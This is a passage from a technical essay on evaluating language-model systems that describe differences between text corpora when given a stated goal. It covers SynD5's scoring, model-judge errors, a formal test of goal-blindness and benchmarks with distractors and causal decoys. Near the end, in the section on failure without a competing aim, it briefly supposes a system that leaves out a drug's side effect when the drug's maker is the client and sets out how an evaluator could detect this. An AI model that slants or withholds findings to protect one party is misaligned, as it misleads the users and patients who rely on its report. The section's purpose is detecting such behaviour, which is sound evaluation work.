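Even the identical description "film" scores below 1, because some of DBpedia's labels differed from the judgments of the Flan-T5 version that checked the articles. These differences may also partly explain the low score for "music". Wang and colleagues found a 26% recognition rate for articles about artists. At that rate, even "is about an artist" could score at most 2 × 0.26 / (0.26 + 1), or about 0.41.

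The choice of measure can change how two systems compare. Across five collections, the full method in *Explaining Datasets in Words* had an average F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for simply asking a language model for topics. The gap on wording was much smaller (0.57 against 0.45). In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that on congressional bills their method, HypotheSAEs, was slightly ahead of the topic-modelling tool BERTopic on F1 (0.67 against 0.65) but behind it on wording (0.78 against 0.88).

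### Pairing several answers

SynD5 has one planted answer per problem. An evaluator who plants several must first decide which of the system's answers to compare with each planted one.

Suppose there are ten texts about athletes and ten about film stars, and the system returns two descriptions, "about team sports" and "about famous people". "About famous people" fits eight of the athlete texts and six of the film-star texts, while "about team sports" fits seven athlete texts and one film-star text. Pairing by largest overlap first would match "famous people" with athletes and leave "team sports" for film stars, for a total overlap of 8 + 1 = 9. The opposite pairing makes more sense and has a higher total, 7 + 6 = 13. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Movva and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also use it, but they pair descriptions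 by how strongly their text labels correlate instead of by the number of shared texts.

One-to-one pairing also prevents a system from getting full credit for repeating itself. When Movva and colleagues looked for five known topics in Wikipedia articles, BERTopic gave redundant descriptions of state highways and missed the topic of battles.

### Which texts to check

The F1 score can be badly misleading if the evaluator checks a SynD5 answer against the problem's own texts. In the earlier example about athletes and celebrities, the planted answer fits six texts in corpus A, and "is in English" fits all ten. The distractor therefore has an F1 score of 2 × 6 / (6 + 10) = 0.75. At a target share of 1, both descriptions fit all ten texts, so the distractor gets a perfect score.

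The evaluator can avoid this by using texts from the whole pool, where topic and language are independent. Only about one English text in 14 has the planted topic, so the F1 score of "is in English" falls to about 0.1. The main drawback is the expense of having a model check every answer against many texts. To save money, Xu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open model that they could run themselves, after finding that it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 95.3% of 600 pairs of a description and a text. But if a description fits only one text in twenty, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, so the evaluator should also check how many of the matching texts the model finds.

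### What a good score looks like

Neither measure has an obvious passing mark. To see what scores to expect, Xu and colleagues ran two controls on their congressional bills. In the "oracle" control, they gave a language model 20 texts for each planted difference, split into two groups by that difference. In the random control, they gave the model 20 texts split arbitrarily into two groups. Both times, the model had to describe what distinguished the groups.

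In the version where each corpus had equal numbers of bills from the target theme and another theme, the oracle scored 0.75 on wording and 0.71 on F1, while the random control scored 0.28 and 0.25. A wording score of 0.75 was therefore about the best a system could expect, and 0.5 was roughly halfway between the controls. A standard method that selects the features that best separate the corpora scored 0.56 on wording, which is 59% of the way from random to oracle, but its F1 of 0.39 was only 32% of the way.

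The random control does not give the lowest possible score, because its texts still contain topics that may earn partial credit. When bills on the target theme made up only a fifth of corpus A, the standard method's F1 score was 0.23, the same as the random control's. Asking a language model directly for the differences did worse still, with a wording score of about 0.06 against 0.35 for random groups. The model was probably describing real differences in the theme that dominated corpus A, but those differences earned no credit. A score well below random can therefore indicate that a system is following a distractor.

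SynD5 has no comparable controls. An evaluator could add an oracle by giving GPT-4 ten texts on each planted topic, all in the same language and genre, and grading its answers with the same judge. If GPT-4 scored only 60%, the full system's 27% would look less like a failure. The evaluator could also run the system on a random split of texts that don't differ on the target dimension, to see how easily an answer can be graded "related" by chance.

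### A valid answer that nobody planted

Under both measures, a system loses points for a true answer that is missing from the answer key, such as "mentions wealth and status" when corpus A is mostly rap. Movva and colleagues therefore add a third measure. They use all of a system's answers to predict which class each text belongs to, then calculate the chance that a random text from the positive class gets a higher prediction than one from the negative class (the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions). An answer that matches no planted topic can still raise this score.

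On SynD5, however, "is in English" would perfectly predict which corpus a text came from. An evaluator who wants to credit unplanted answers must therefore check that they are relevant to the goal as well as valid.

Language models can help check validity, but their estimates may be too high. When Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of Air Canada with reviews of its low-cost subsidiary, their validator rated the validity of "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, while crowd workers rated it at 0.16. In another experiment, they trained a Flan-T5 model to propose the hypotheses that it rated as most valid. Most of the apparent gain in validity came from proposals that the model overrated, since its own estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.37 while the crowd workers' estimate rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

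To rule out a chance difference, the evaluator can draw a few hundred more texts with the same planted values and see whether the difference remains. If it does, the answer belongs in a separate category for answers that are valid and relevant but unplanted.

### Errors by model judges

Both of SynD5's robustness checks rely on language models, so neither shows how often people would agree with the verdicts. Models have since become much better at comparing answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that recent models given a reference answer agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another. They add that this approach would have been much less convincing two years earlier, when SynD5 appeared.

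DeepSeek v3 judged answers to mathematics problems much better when it could see the reference answer. Its agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A planted answer provides such a reference. But Chandak and colleagues also say that the question must be specific enough to have only one correct answer, apart from paraphrases, and "how do these corpora differ in topic?" is often not that specific.

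Numerical answers are much easier to judge. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 agreed with fixed rules on 99.31% of about 70,000 answers to questions whose solution was a whole number. Free-text answers are harder, and judges differ in which mistakes they make:

- **Too strict:** The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. It sometimes rejected an answer for being true but underspecified, as SynD5's judge would probably do with "is about sports".
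- **Too lenient:** For the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 often failed to notice that an answer had lost the key meaning of the reference.

An incomplete answer key can make even a capable judge too strict. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied factual questions with lists of accepted answers. Among 624 answers, a judge that relied on these lists wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, and most of the wrong rejections were due to incomplete lists. For 26 correct answers that the dataset had marked wrong, judges given only the list gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges also given retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. SynD5 has only one answer-key entry per problem, but a judge can use its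 texts in place of retrieved facts, by checking whether an unexpected answer is true of them.

Feng, Zhang and Chen also ran several judges twice on the same answers. Verdicts such as "partial" and "coarser" were among the least repeatable, while verdicts of simply correct or incorrect were much more stable. SynD5's "related" is a similar in-between label, so lenient scores may also be noisier. Xu and colleagues reduce such noise by running the judge five times and averaging the results, but this doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict.

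A judge's consistent errors are less harmful when they affect all systems equally. If a judge rejects a share b of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, a system with true accuracy p scores p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.03, systems that are right 40% and 20% of the time would score about 34% and 18%, so the gap narrows but the order stays correct. But if the better system tended to give narrower answers and the judge rejected 60% of its correct ones, it would also score about 18%.

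Feng, Zhang and Chen compared ways of estimating how likely a model's answers are to be correct, and found that the grading method changed which did best. For 141 answers graded by exact match with the list, adjusted estimates beat the model's own stated confidence, but they did worse when people graded the same answers. Exact matching had rejected 42% of the correct answers, which favoured estimates that gave those answers low confidence. An evaluator who compares systems on SynD5 should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each system separately, including some of the answers it rejected.

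## What it means for a system to ignore a stated goal

A system that answers "is in English" to a question about topic may still have taken the question into account. The best system that Zhong and colleagues tested on SynD5 got 73% of the problems wrong, yet its answers clearly depended on the goal.

### SynD5's main experiment

Zhong and colleagues ran several proposers with and without the goal, and with and without the validator. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

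| Proposer | Goal and validator | Validator, no goal | Goal, no validator | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SynD5** | | | | |
| Flan-T5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| **New York Times version** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 61 | 24 | 22 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 28 | 22 | 16 |

Some of these figures come from two appendix tables with misprinted column heads. One table repeats GPT-4's main results, which shows the order of its columns. The newspaper results presumably follow the same order.

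With a validator, stating the goal added 10 points for text-davinci-003, 17 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. On 300 problems, each of these gains is more than three times its standard error. Flan-T5's gain of 2 points could be chance. GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 only because it did better without a goal, so the size of the gain is a poor way to rank proposers.

Scores on the newspaper articles were about twice as high. Labels like "politics" and "Italy" may be easier to match than "a sports team recruiting athletes", and the articles are all in English, so differences in language can't interfere. Zhong and colleagues did not test either explanation.

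A system without a validator picks one of its proposer's 60 suggestions at random, so its accuracy in those columns is the average share of suggestions that are correct. About 8% of GPT-4's suggestions, or roughly five in 60, were correct when it had the goal, compared with three in 60 when it did not. That difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence of a difference is stronger for GPT-3.5, whose share rose from 3% without the goal to 8% with it.

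The validator raised GPT-4's accuracy from 5% to 15% even when there was no goal. Zhong and colleagues note that many suggestions are no truer of corpus A than of corpus B, and the validator removes those. This could explain why accuracy rose even if the validator's main effect is to favour the distractor.

The runs without a goal also test the assumption that a system that ignores the goal will report the strongest difference. A system that always did so could be right at most 17% of the time. GPT-4 scored 15% under strict scoring, which is within that limit, but under lenient scoring 43% of the same answers were at least related to the planted one. Unless the judge was very generous, GPT-4 often reported something other than the distractor even without a goal. On the newspaper version, it scored 28% without a goal, even under strict scoring.

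### An exact definition

A system ignores the goal for a pair of corpora if the probability of each answer is the same for any two goals g and g′:

P(answer | A, B, g) = P(answer | A, B, g′)

A single answer can't show whether a system ignores its goal, because the definition compares what the system does under different goals. Suppose a system runs many times on the same corpora. When the question is about topic, it names the topic in 40% of runs, the language in 50% and something else in 10%. When the question is about language, the figures are 20%, 70% and 10%. This system does not ignore the goal, because changing the question changes how often it gives each answer. That is true even though language is its most common answer to both questions and it usually gets the topic question wrong.

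We can measure how much the goal matters by adding up the absolute changes in probability and halving the sum. Here that gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. This quantity, the total variation distance, is 0 for a goal-blind system and 1 for a system that never gives the same answer to both questions. A system can have a high value and still use the goal badly, because its answers may change in the wrong direction.

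By this definition, GPT-4 with a validator did not ignore the goal on SynD5 as a whole, because removing the goal lowered its accuracy from 27% to 15%. It may still have ignored the goal on many individual problems.

Removing the goal may also remove more than the name of the target dimension. In the problem format that Zhong and colleagues published with their code, the goal has four fields, which describe the dataset, the origin of the corpora, the user and what the user wants to know. Some of that context could help with any comparison. A cleaner test would change only the last field, for example from topic to language, and check whether the answer changes to match.

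### Other ways to get the same wrong answer

A system can use the goal and still fail. Each kind of failure calls for a different check.

| What went wrong | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The goal had no effect | State a different goal and keep the texts |
| The proposer never found the target difference | Run the same problem without a distractor |
| The model found the target difference but reported the distractor | Ask it to list every difference it can find |
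| The proposer suggested the right answer but the selection step chose the distractor | Remove irrelevant suggestions before ranking |
| The validator underrated the right answer | Score suggestions with the texts' known labels |
| The answer was on target but too broad | Compare the texts it fits with those the planted answer fits |

Failing to find a difference is common even when nothing competes with it. In a preliminary experiment, Zhong and colleagues compared their own descriptions of small groups of Wikipedia texts with GPT-3's. The researchers found a difference that GPT-3 had missed in about a third of the cases, and GPT-3 found something they had missed in almost every case.

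Running SynD5 without distractors would show how much of the error comes from them. GPT-4 scores 27% with distractors, so if it scored 30% without them, they would account for very little of its error. If it scored 90%, they would be lowering its score by 63 points.

A model may also detect something and leave it out of its answer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a task instruction changes what a model reports, not what it can perceive. The paper is about the opposite problem from SynD5's, in which models stick to their task and fail to mention a safety hazard outside it. It also predicts that a general instruction to watch for anything unusual will not fix this unless it covers the specific hazard. A model tested on SynD5 may likewise detect a difference without including it in its answer, which is why the check asks for a full list.

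The validator could also have caused errors. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples from OpenD5, whose texts are mostly in English, but a SynD5 corpus may be entirely in Korean. If the validator fails to detect that six Korean texts are about recruiting athletes, it will give the correct suggestion a low score. An evaluator could check for such errors by replacing the validator's outputs with the topic and language assigned to each text.

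Lenient scoring gives partial credit to an answer that is on target but too broad, such as "is about sports". This error is not evidence that the system ignored the goal.

### One stray suggestion among sixty

The selection step can turn a small error by the proposer into a wrong answer. Suppose the corpora are about athletes and celebrities, and the goal is about topic. Of the proposer's 60 suggestions, 59 concern subject matter, and several of those name the planted topic. The last is "is in English". Because the validator ranks by validity alone, "is in English" comes first with a validity of 1, and the next best suggestion has 0.6.

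The next table shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It assumes that every list contains the planted answer, that the validator measures validity perfectly and breaks ties at random, and that each suggestion has the same independent chance of naming the distractor.

| Chance that a suggestion names the distractor | Lists with at least one such suggestion | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
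| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 62% |
| 3% | 84% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 21% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 17% |

A proposer that followed the goal in 97% of its suggestions could therefore score about the same as GPT-4. A user who saw only the final answers might think the proposer had mostly ignored the goal.

Suggestions are not really independent. The system needed about ten prompts to collect 60 suggestions per problem, and it sometimes repeated an idea in other words. If 3% of prompts produced the distractor, and each of those produced it in all six suggestions, only 26% of lists would contain the distractor and accuracy would be 78%.

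It is unknown how often the proposers made suggestions irrelevant to the goal on SynD5. On real problems from OpenD5, the researchers rated 12% of text-davinci-003's suggestions irrelevant even though the model was given the goal. At that rate, nearly every list of 60 would contain at least one irrelevant suggestion, though the irrelevant suggestions would not always include the strongest difference.

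Selection can't fully explain GPT-4's score, however. Only 8% of its suggestions were correct when it had the goal, and about three-quarters were unrelated to the planted answer. Many lists may not have contained the right answer.

The obvious fix is to discard irrelevant suggestions before ranking the rest, but in 2023 no sufficiently good judge of relevance was easily available. GPT-4's relevance grades had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the researchers' own, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.10 for crowd workers'. Still, even a mediocre judge should be able to tell that "is in English" doesn't describe a topic.

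### Classifying the wrong answers

Zhong and colleagues did not report how many of the wrong answers named the distractor, though counting them would have taken little work. According to the notes with their code, the system saves every suggestion with its estimated validity, its score on each text and the prompt that produced it. An evaluator could check whether the saved lists included the planted answer and the distractor, and which ranked higher.

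*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question about an image. It counts the attributes that the model mentions and calculates the share that belong to distractors. Accuracy was above 97% when this share was below 20%, but fell to nearly zero when it exceeded 50%.

Adding distractors to the image raised the share of mentioned attributes that belonged to distractors, but not the total number the models mentioned. Larger distractors had a similar effect. To see whether these mentions caused the errors, the experimenters blocked the model's attention to the words for distractor attributes or for target attributes. This changed accuracy greatly, so the mentions probably influence the answer.

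A similar measure for SynD5 would be the share of a proposer's suggestions that concern the distractor. If stating the goal lowered that share from 50% to 5%, the proposer would be making good use of the goal, even if the final answer was wrong just as often.

### Does naming the relevant feature help?

Several experiments have tested instructions in simpler settings, where a model only has to choose between two features. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a test built from short sentences that each have two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location.

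Each model saw one sentence labelled X and one labelled Y, and then had to label a third. The two labelled sentences differed in both features, so the labels alone could not show which feature mattered. One version of the instruction named the feature, and the other replaced the name with "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts with each version.

When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. When it named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and two large models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The original GPT-3, which was just as large but lacked that training, did poorly, and so did smaller models that had it.

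People who weren't told what to look for guessed, except when the relevant feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio". They were right every time on that task, apparently because negation was so noticeable that they didn't need the instruction. A perfect score on it is therefore no evidence that someone used the instruction.

Text-davinci-003 is also the proposer that scored 12% on SynD5. It could evidently use a stated feature when it only had to check whether a sentence had that feature. SynD5 is harder because "topic" names only a dimension, so the model has to work out which topic is more common in one set of ten texts than in another, then describe it at the right level of detail. Difficulty with these steps is a more plausible reason for the low score than a general inability to follow instructions, but the two tests differ too much to be sure.

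Tamkin and colleagues also found that the original GPT-3 could learn to handle ambiguity after fine-tuning on only 272 examples from four of the tasks. On the other two tasks, where labelled examples gradually revealed the relevant feature, it caught up with text-davinci-002. It did not improve when they fine-tuned it on similar examples in which only one feature varied. A proposer trained on pairs of corpora with a single planted difference might likewise never learn to use the goal, because it would not need the goal to find the difference.

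How much an instruction helps depends on the feature it names. Si and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 pairs of sentences whose labels could be explained equally well by whether the first sentence implied the second or by a competing feature, such as the type of text. The table shows how often the model followed the competing feature when the two disagreed.

| Competing feature | No instruction | Instruction to use it |
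|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 29% | 71% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 40% | 81% |
| Second sentence contains a negative word | 35% | 63% |
| Length of the second sentence | 27% | 34% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 39% | 35% |

The instruction worked well for the type of text but hardly at all for length or word overlap. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised the figures for the two types of text to more than 95% but did not raise the figure for length. SynD5's dimensions (topic, genre and language) resemble the type of text much more than length. The benchmark may therefore test the kind of goal that models follow most easily, and a goal about sentence length could be harder.

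Newer experiments also find that training matters. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) told models how biased a coin was and then measured the probability they gave heads. Models without instruction training generally gave heads 60 to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-trained models did better, especially when the coin was supposed to land the same way every time. Larger models did not do substantially better than smaller ones, unlike in AmbiBench.

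An instruction may also have less effect once a model has started on something else. *DeRail* (2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The experimenters changed the instruction while keeping the images and the robot's position the same, as the definition of ignoring a goal requires. Changing the instruction after 24 steps of the original task shifted the model's visual attention less than the same change at the start, by 46% in one camera view and 55% in the other. The model often kept attending to the old target.

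The D5 system should not ignore the goal, because it states the goal in every prompt before the proposer suggests anything. But an AI agent might ignore a request to compare the cost of two drugs if it has just spent an hour comparing their side effects.

### Later systems for comparing datasets

Most later systems for comparing datasets rank differences by how well they predict which dataset a text belongs to. These systems would need an extra step to pass a test like SynD5.

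In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues fit a statistical model whose features are predicates. The method repeatedly removes the least useful predicate and looks for one that fits the data better. The researchers say users can easily steer it towards a particular property, such as the subareas of a set of maths problems. But it optimises only the fit to the data, so a preference for relevant predicates has to come from outside that objective, as in D5.

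Returning several predicates would not necessarily help. On a SynD5 problem with language as the distractor, "is in English" already predicts the corpus perfectly. Once the model includes it, adding "is sports-related" can't improve the predictions, however relevant it is.

Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Xu and colleagues, a statistical method selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model then describes them in words. The user supplies texts and labels but no goal. The method from Xu and colleagues lets a researcher specify background variables to compare within, which narrows the search without stating a goal in words.

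This design does the proposer's work earlier. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that when such a network is pretrained on an outside dataset, its training has in effect already generated the hypotheses. The goal can't influence which features exist, so if none of them corresponds to the difference the user wants, the system will miss it no matter how clearly the user asks.

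Jiang and colleagues use a ready-made network of this kind, with about 61,500 labelled features. To compare real datasets, they take the 200 features whose frequency differs most and ask a language model to summarise the most significant and interesting differences. They use the same request for every comparison, and it closely resembles the general request in SynD5's runs without a goal.

The same toolkit does accept a user's query for two other tasks, grouping and retrieving texts, where it can keep only the features whose labels resemble a phrase such as "tone". Applying this filter before ranking differences would remove "is in English" from a comparison of topics. The D5 system's selection step lacks such a filter. The filter would work only as well as the labels, though. A search for "tone" might well discard the feature about question-and-answer transitions, even though that feature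 correctly identified an "organized" tone.

Nobody appears to have published results on SynD5 for models newer than GPT-4. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since the original experiments cost about $2.40 per problem in model fees at 2023 prices. Current models follow instructions and compare texts much better, so they would probably score far higher. The size of the improvement is hard to guess, because some of the errors in 2023 came from strict grading and possibly from the validator, and a better proposer would not fix those.

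### Failure without a competing aim

SynD5 can't show that a system is pursuing a different goal, even when the system repeatedly answers a different question from the one its user asked. Naive Bayes makes the same mistake when it returns "the" for a question about topic, though it only counts words. The D5 system's validator does apply a criterion other than the user's goal, but its designers chose that criterion and described it openly.

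A simpler description, from psychology, is weak selective attention. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing the cognitive abilities of AI systems, treats selective attention and stimulus-driven attention as separate abilities. Selective attention means concentrating on information relevant to the current goal and ignoring the rest. Stimulus-driven attention means responding to whatever is new or changing in the environment. A system with weak selective attention could report the language of a text just because the language stands out, without having any purpose in reporting it.

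To show that a system has a competing aim, an evaluator would need to find a pattern that neither salience nor habit explains. Suppose a system compares the two drugs many times, with the same reports and the same question about side effects. It mentions paranoia when the prompt names a hospital as the client, but leaves it out when the client is the maker of drug A. Because the reports are the same each time, the strength of the difference between them can't explain the omission. The evaluator would have good reason to investigate whether the system was protecting the manufacturer. SynD5 doesn't test for this pattern because it never varies who benefits from an answer.

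## Irrelevant features, decoys and confounded groups as distractors

SynD5's distractor is a true difference between the corpora, and it is a wrong answer only because the user asked about something else. Other benchmarks contain distractors that are wrong for different reasons. The doctor's comparison of two drugs could include all of them:

| Distractor | Example | What a system must do to reject it |
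|---|---|---|
| Difference that is off the goal | Most patients on drug A wrote in Spanish, but the doctor asked about side effects | Use the goal |
| Irrelevant feature | Several of the first reports on drug A mention rain, but rain is equally common in the full sets for both drugs | Check the pattern on enough data |
| Correlated decoy | Coffee drinkers report more headaches, but only because night workers drink more coffee and sleep less | Tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it |
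| Confounded groups | Patients on drug A mention poor sleep more often, but only because more of them are in hospital | Compare like with like |

Rain would be a wrong answer no matter what the doctor asked, so a system can reject it without reading the goal. A good score on irrelevant features is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do on SynD5.

### Features that play no part in the outcome

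In *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system receives examples with known outcomes and has to work out what decides the outcome. Some of the synthetic datasets describe college applicants. The hidden rule might be that students with an A in maths get in and everyone else doesn't. To make the problem harder, Liu and colleagues add 3, 6 or 10 features that aren't part of the rule, such as extracurricular activities.

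They score the answers with a hypothesis discovery rate (HDR), which is the product of two numbers:

HDR = FDR × RC

FDR, the feature discovery rate, is the share of the true features that the system mentions. RC, relationship correctness, is the average rating, from 0 to 1, that a GPT-4o judge gives the system's account of how those features affect the outcome.

Suppose admission depends on five features. A system mentions four of them, and the judge rates its descriptions 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Then FDR = 4/5 = 0.8, RC = 2.5/4 = 0.625, and HDR = 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The number of features mentioned cancels out, so HDR is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of true features.

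This formula does not penalize false claims. A system could list every feature as relevant, including the distractors, and still get a perfect FDR. Naming a distractor lowers the score only if it displaces a correct hypothesis or worsens the description of one.

Scores fell sharply when Liu and colleagues added distractors. They tested four models with HypoGeniC, a method that keeps up to 20 hypotheses and scores each by how well it predicts the examples. The model they call DeepSeek, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, fell from 93.8% in the simplest setting to 38.3%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.0% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's long reasoning made it more sensitive to noise.

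The evidence for a difference between the two models is weak. The four models' scores in the simplest setting were 75.0%, 81.3%, 87.5% and 93.8%. These are all multiples of one-sixteenth, as they would be if each score were the average of only four ratings in steps of 0.25. If so, moving one rating by one step changes a score by about 6 points, more than the gap between the two models with distractors. The overall drop is too large to explain this way.

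Irrelevant features can look important in a small sample. HypoGeniC forms its first hypotheses from ten examples. If half of all students have a certain irrelevant feature, it has about an 11% chance of matching the outcome, or its opposite, in at least eight of ten examples. With ten such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 69%. HypoGeniC then works through 200 training examples, which should expose most of these coincidences, but only if it tests the right alternatives.

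Irrelevant features are one of several sources of difficulty. DeepSeek did about as badly without distractors when Liu and colleagues flipped some of the outcomes at random (40.0%) or when the rule combined several features (38.8%).

Across all the synthetic problems, HypoGeniC mentioned an average of 93 to 98% of the true features, but its descriptions of their effects had average ratings of only 0.43 to 0.48. For example, it might report that maths grades matter but get the required grade wrong. Distractors may do much of their damage by making it harder to work out the exact rule.

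### Irrelevant columns and a stated goal

The synthetic part of *DiscoveryBench* (2024) combines irrelevant features with a stated goal. It has 903 tasks in 48 domains, and each task has a data table. A language model picks a domain, such as ancient architecture, and proposes a hypothesis about an outcome. It then writes a formula that computes the outcome from other columns, and may write further formulas for those columns. These formulas form a tree with the outcome at the top. The model also invents distractor columns outside the tree.

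The evaluator fills in the table from the bottom of the tree up, then adds noise and deletes some values. Hiding columns in the middle of the tree makes a task harder, because the system has to connect the outcome to causes further down.

The evaluator writes the goal by leaving out one part of the planted hypothesis and asking the system to find it. That part can be the relationship, the variables or the context in which the relationship holds. If the goal is to find how socioeconomic status affects college completion, the system is given both variables and can ignore every other column. Distractors become an obstacle when the goal is to find which variables matter. On the benchmark's real tasks, the best agent found relationships more easily than variables or contexts.

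*DiscoveryBench* also penalises distractors that end up in the answer. For each part of the planted hypothesis, a judge checks whether the system has the right context, then compares the variables and the relationship. The score is

HMS = context F1 × average of (variable F1 × relationship accuracy)

Here the average covers the parts with matching contexts. Relationship accuracy is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a description that is correct but too broad, and 0 otherwise. Suppose exam results depend on study time and sleep, and a system names study time, sleep and shoe size. Its variables have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.8. If the context is right and the relationship is exact, the system scores 80 instead of 100. Under the formula in *HypoBench*, adding shoe size would not have lowered the score.

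In 2024, the best agent that received no feedback on its score got only 14.1 on the synthetic tasks and 16.3 on the real ones. With the simplest agent, GPT-4 Turbo did best of three models on the real tasks but worst on the synthetic ones. A later test suite for scientific agents, *AstaBench* (2025), includes DiscoveryBench, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) gives 33.7 as the best DiscoveryBench score reported there.

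### Answers from memory

A model may also avoid irrelevant features without using the data, by relying on prior knowledge of what usually matters. One dataset in *HypoBench* concerns daily hours of sunlight at sites in the sea. Water clarity and cloud cover are part of the planted answer, and 14 other variables are not. GPT-4o-mini named both correct variables without any data and scored 62.5%, and no method given the data scored higher. All four models also scored above 50% on the simplest admissions problems by guessing.

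*DSGym* (2026) reports that a substantial portion of the tasks in current data-science benchmarks can be solved without the data. On the real tasks in *DiscoveryBench*, Llama 3 scored 11.5 when given only the goal and a description of the dataset, and 12.1 when it could analyse the data using the simplest agent.

Liu and colleagues tested for this by inverting the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths get in. The judge gives 0 to any description that contradicts the true relationship. A model that says good grades help, whatever the data show, will therefore score well on the ordinary version and 0 on the inverted one.

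With few features or simple rules, all the models except GPT-4o-mini still found the inverted rule. As the rules became more complex, the four models' average score fell below 15%. Qwen, a 72-billion-parameter model, dropped to 0% when there were many distractors. DeepSeek did best on the harder inverted problems, although distractors had hurt its performance the most in the main test. Liu and colleagues credit its reasoning, which may help more when a model can't rely on common sense.

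Common sense is of little use for guessing the answer in SynD5 because Zhong and colleagues drew the topics at random. Corpus A is no more likely to be about athletes than about celebrities. With real collections, a system comparing two drugs might report a side effect it picked up from the medical literature in training, even if the patients never mention it. An evaluator could check for this by swapping the two drugs' patient reports. If the system names the same side effect for drug A before and after the swap, it isn't using the reports.

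### Decoys that share a cause with the right answer

A correlated decoy is harder to reject than an irrelevant feature, because more data does not remove the correlation. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark with such decoys. The system being tested receives a table with 53 to 65 columns and between one and ten million rows, and the name of an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. It has to discover what affects the outcome, with no hint about which columns matter or how many effects there are.

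The benchmark has 15 such tables, with column names and typical values taken from real datasets. The evaluator generates each table's rows from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes plus random variation. The 15 models contain 351 planted mechanisms in total. In one, going more than 47 days without a purchase makes a customer six percentage points more likely to leave.

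A decoy shares a cause with one of the true causes but has no effect on the outcome. Suppose half of an online shop's customers live far from the warehouse. Of these, 90% get slow deliveries and 90% buy parcel insurance, while both figures are 10% for customers who live nearby. Slow delivery raises the chance that a customer leaves from 10% to 40%, and insurance has no effect on that chance.

Among insured customers, 82% have slow deliveries (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 34.6% leave. Among uninsured customers, only 18% have slow deliveries, and 15.4% leave. A system that compares the two groups will find a gap of 19 points, and with ten million rows it will only be more certain of that gap. But insurance doesn't cause customers to leave, so the shop would lose just as many if it stopped selling it.

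Decoys can also be entire datasets. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which an agent must first choose suitable data for a prediction task. One decoy is labeled as six months of records but contains only two weeks. Another is a billing dataset whose event names resemble the financial terms in the task. An agent that chooses by matching words will pick the wrong dataset, though it can find the problem by opening the file.

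### Testing a claim by intervening

Because the evaluator has the equations, it can test any claim about the shop by experiment. To test the claim about insurance, it sets insurance to "yes" for every simulated customer, recomputes everything that depends on insurance, and leaves the rest of the model alone. It then does the same with "no". The effect of changing a variable T from t₀ to t₁ is

τ = E[Y | do(T = t₁), c] − E[Y | do(T = t₀), c]

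Y is the outcome, E is the average over simulated customers, and c is any condition in the claim, such as "for new customers". "Do" marks a value the evaluator has set rather than just observed. For insurance, 25% of customers leave either way, so τ = 0 and the claim fails. For slow delivery, τ = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

OpenHypBench uses 60,000 pairs of simulated cases for each claim. A claim must also give the right direction and conditions, and a size within 10% of the measured effect. If slow delivery adds 30 points, an estimate of 20 is wrong.

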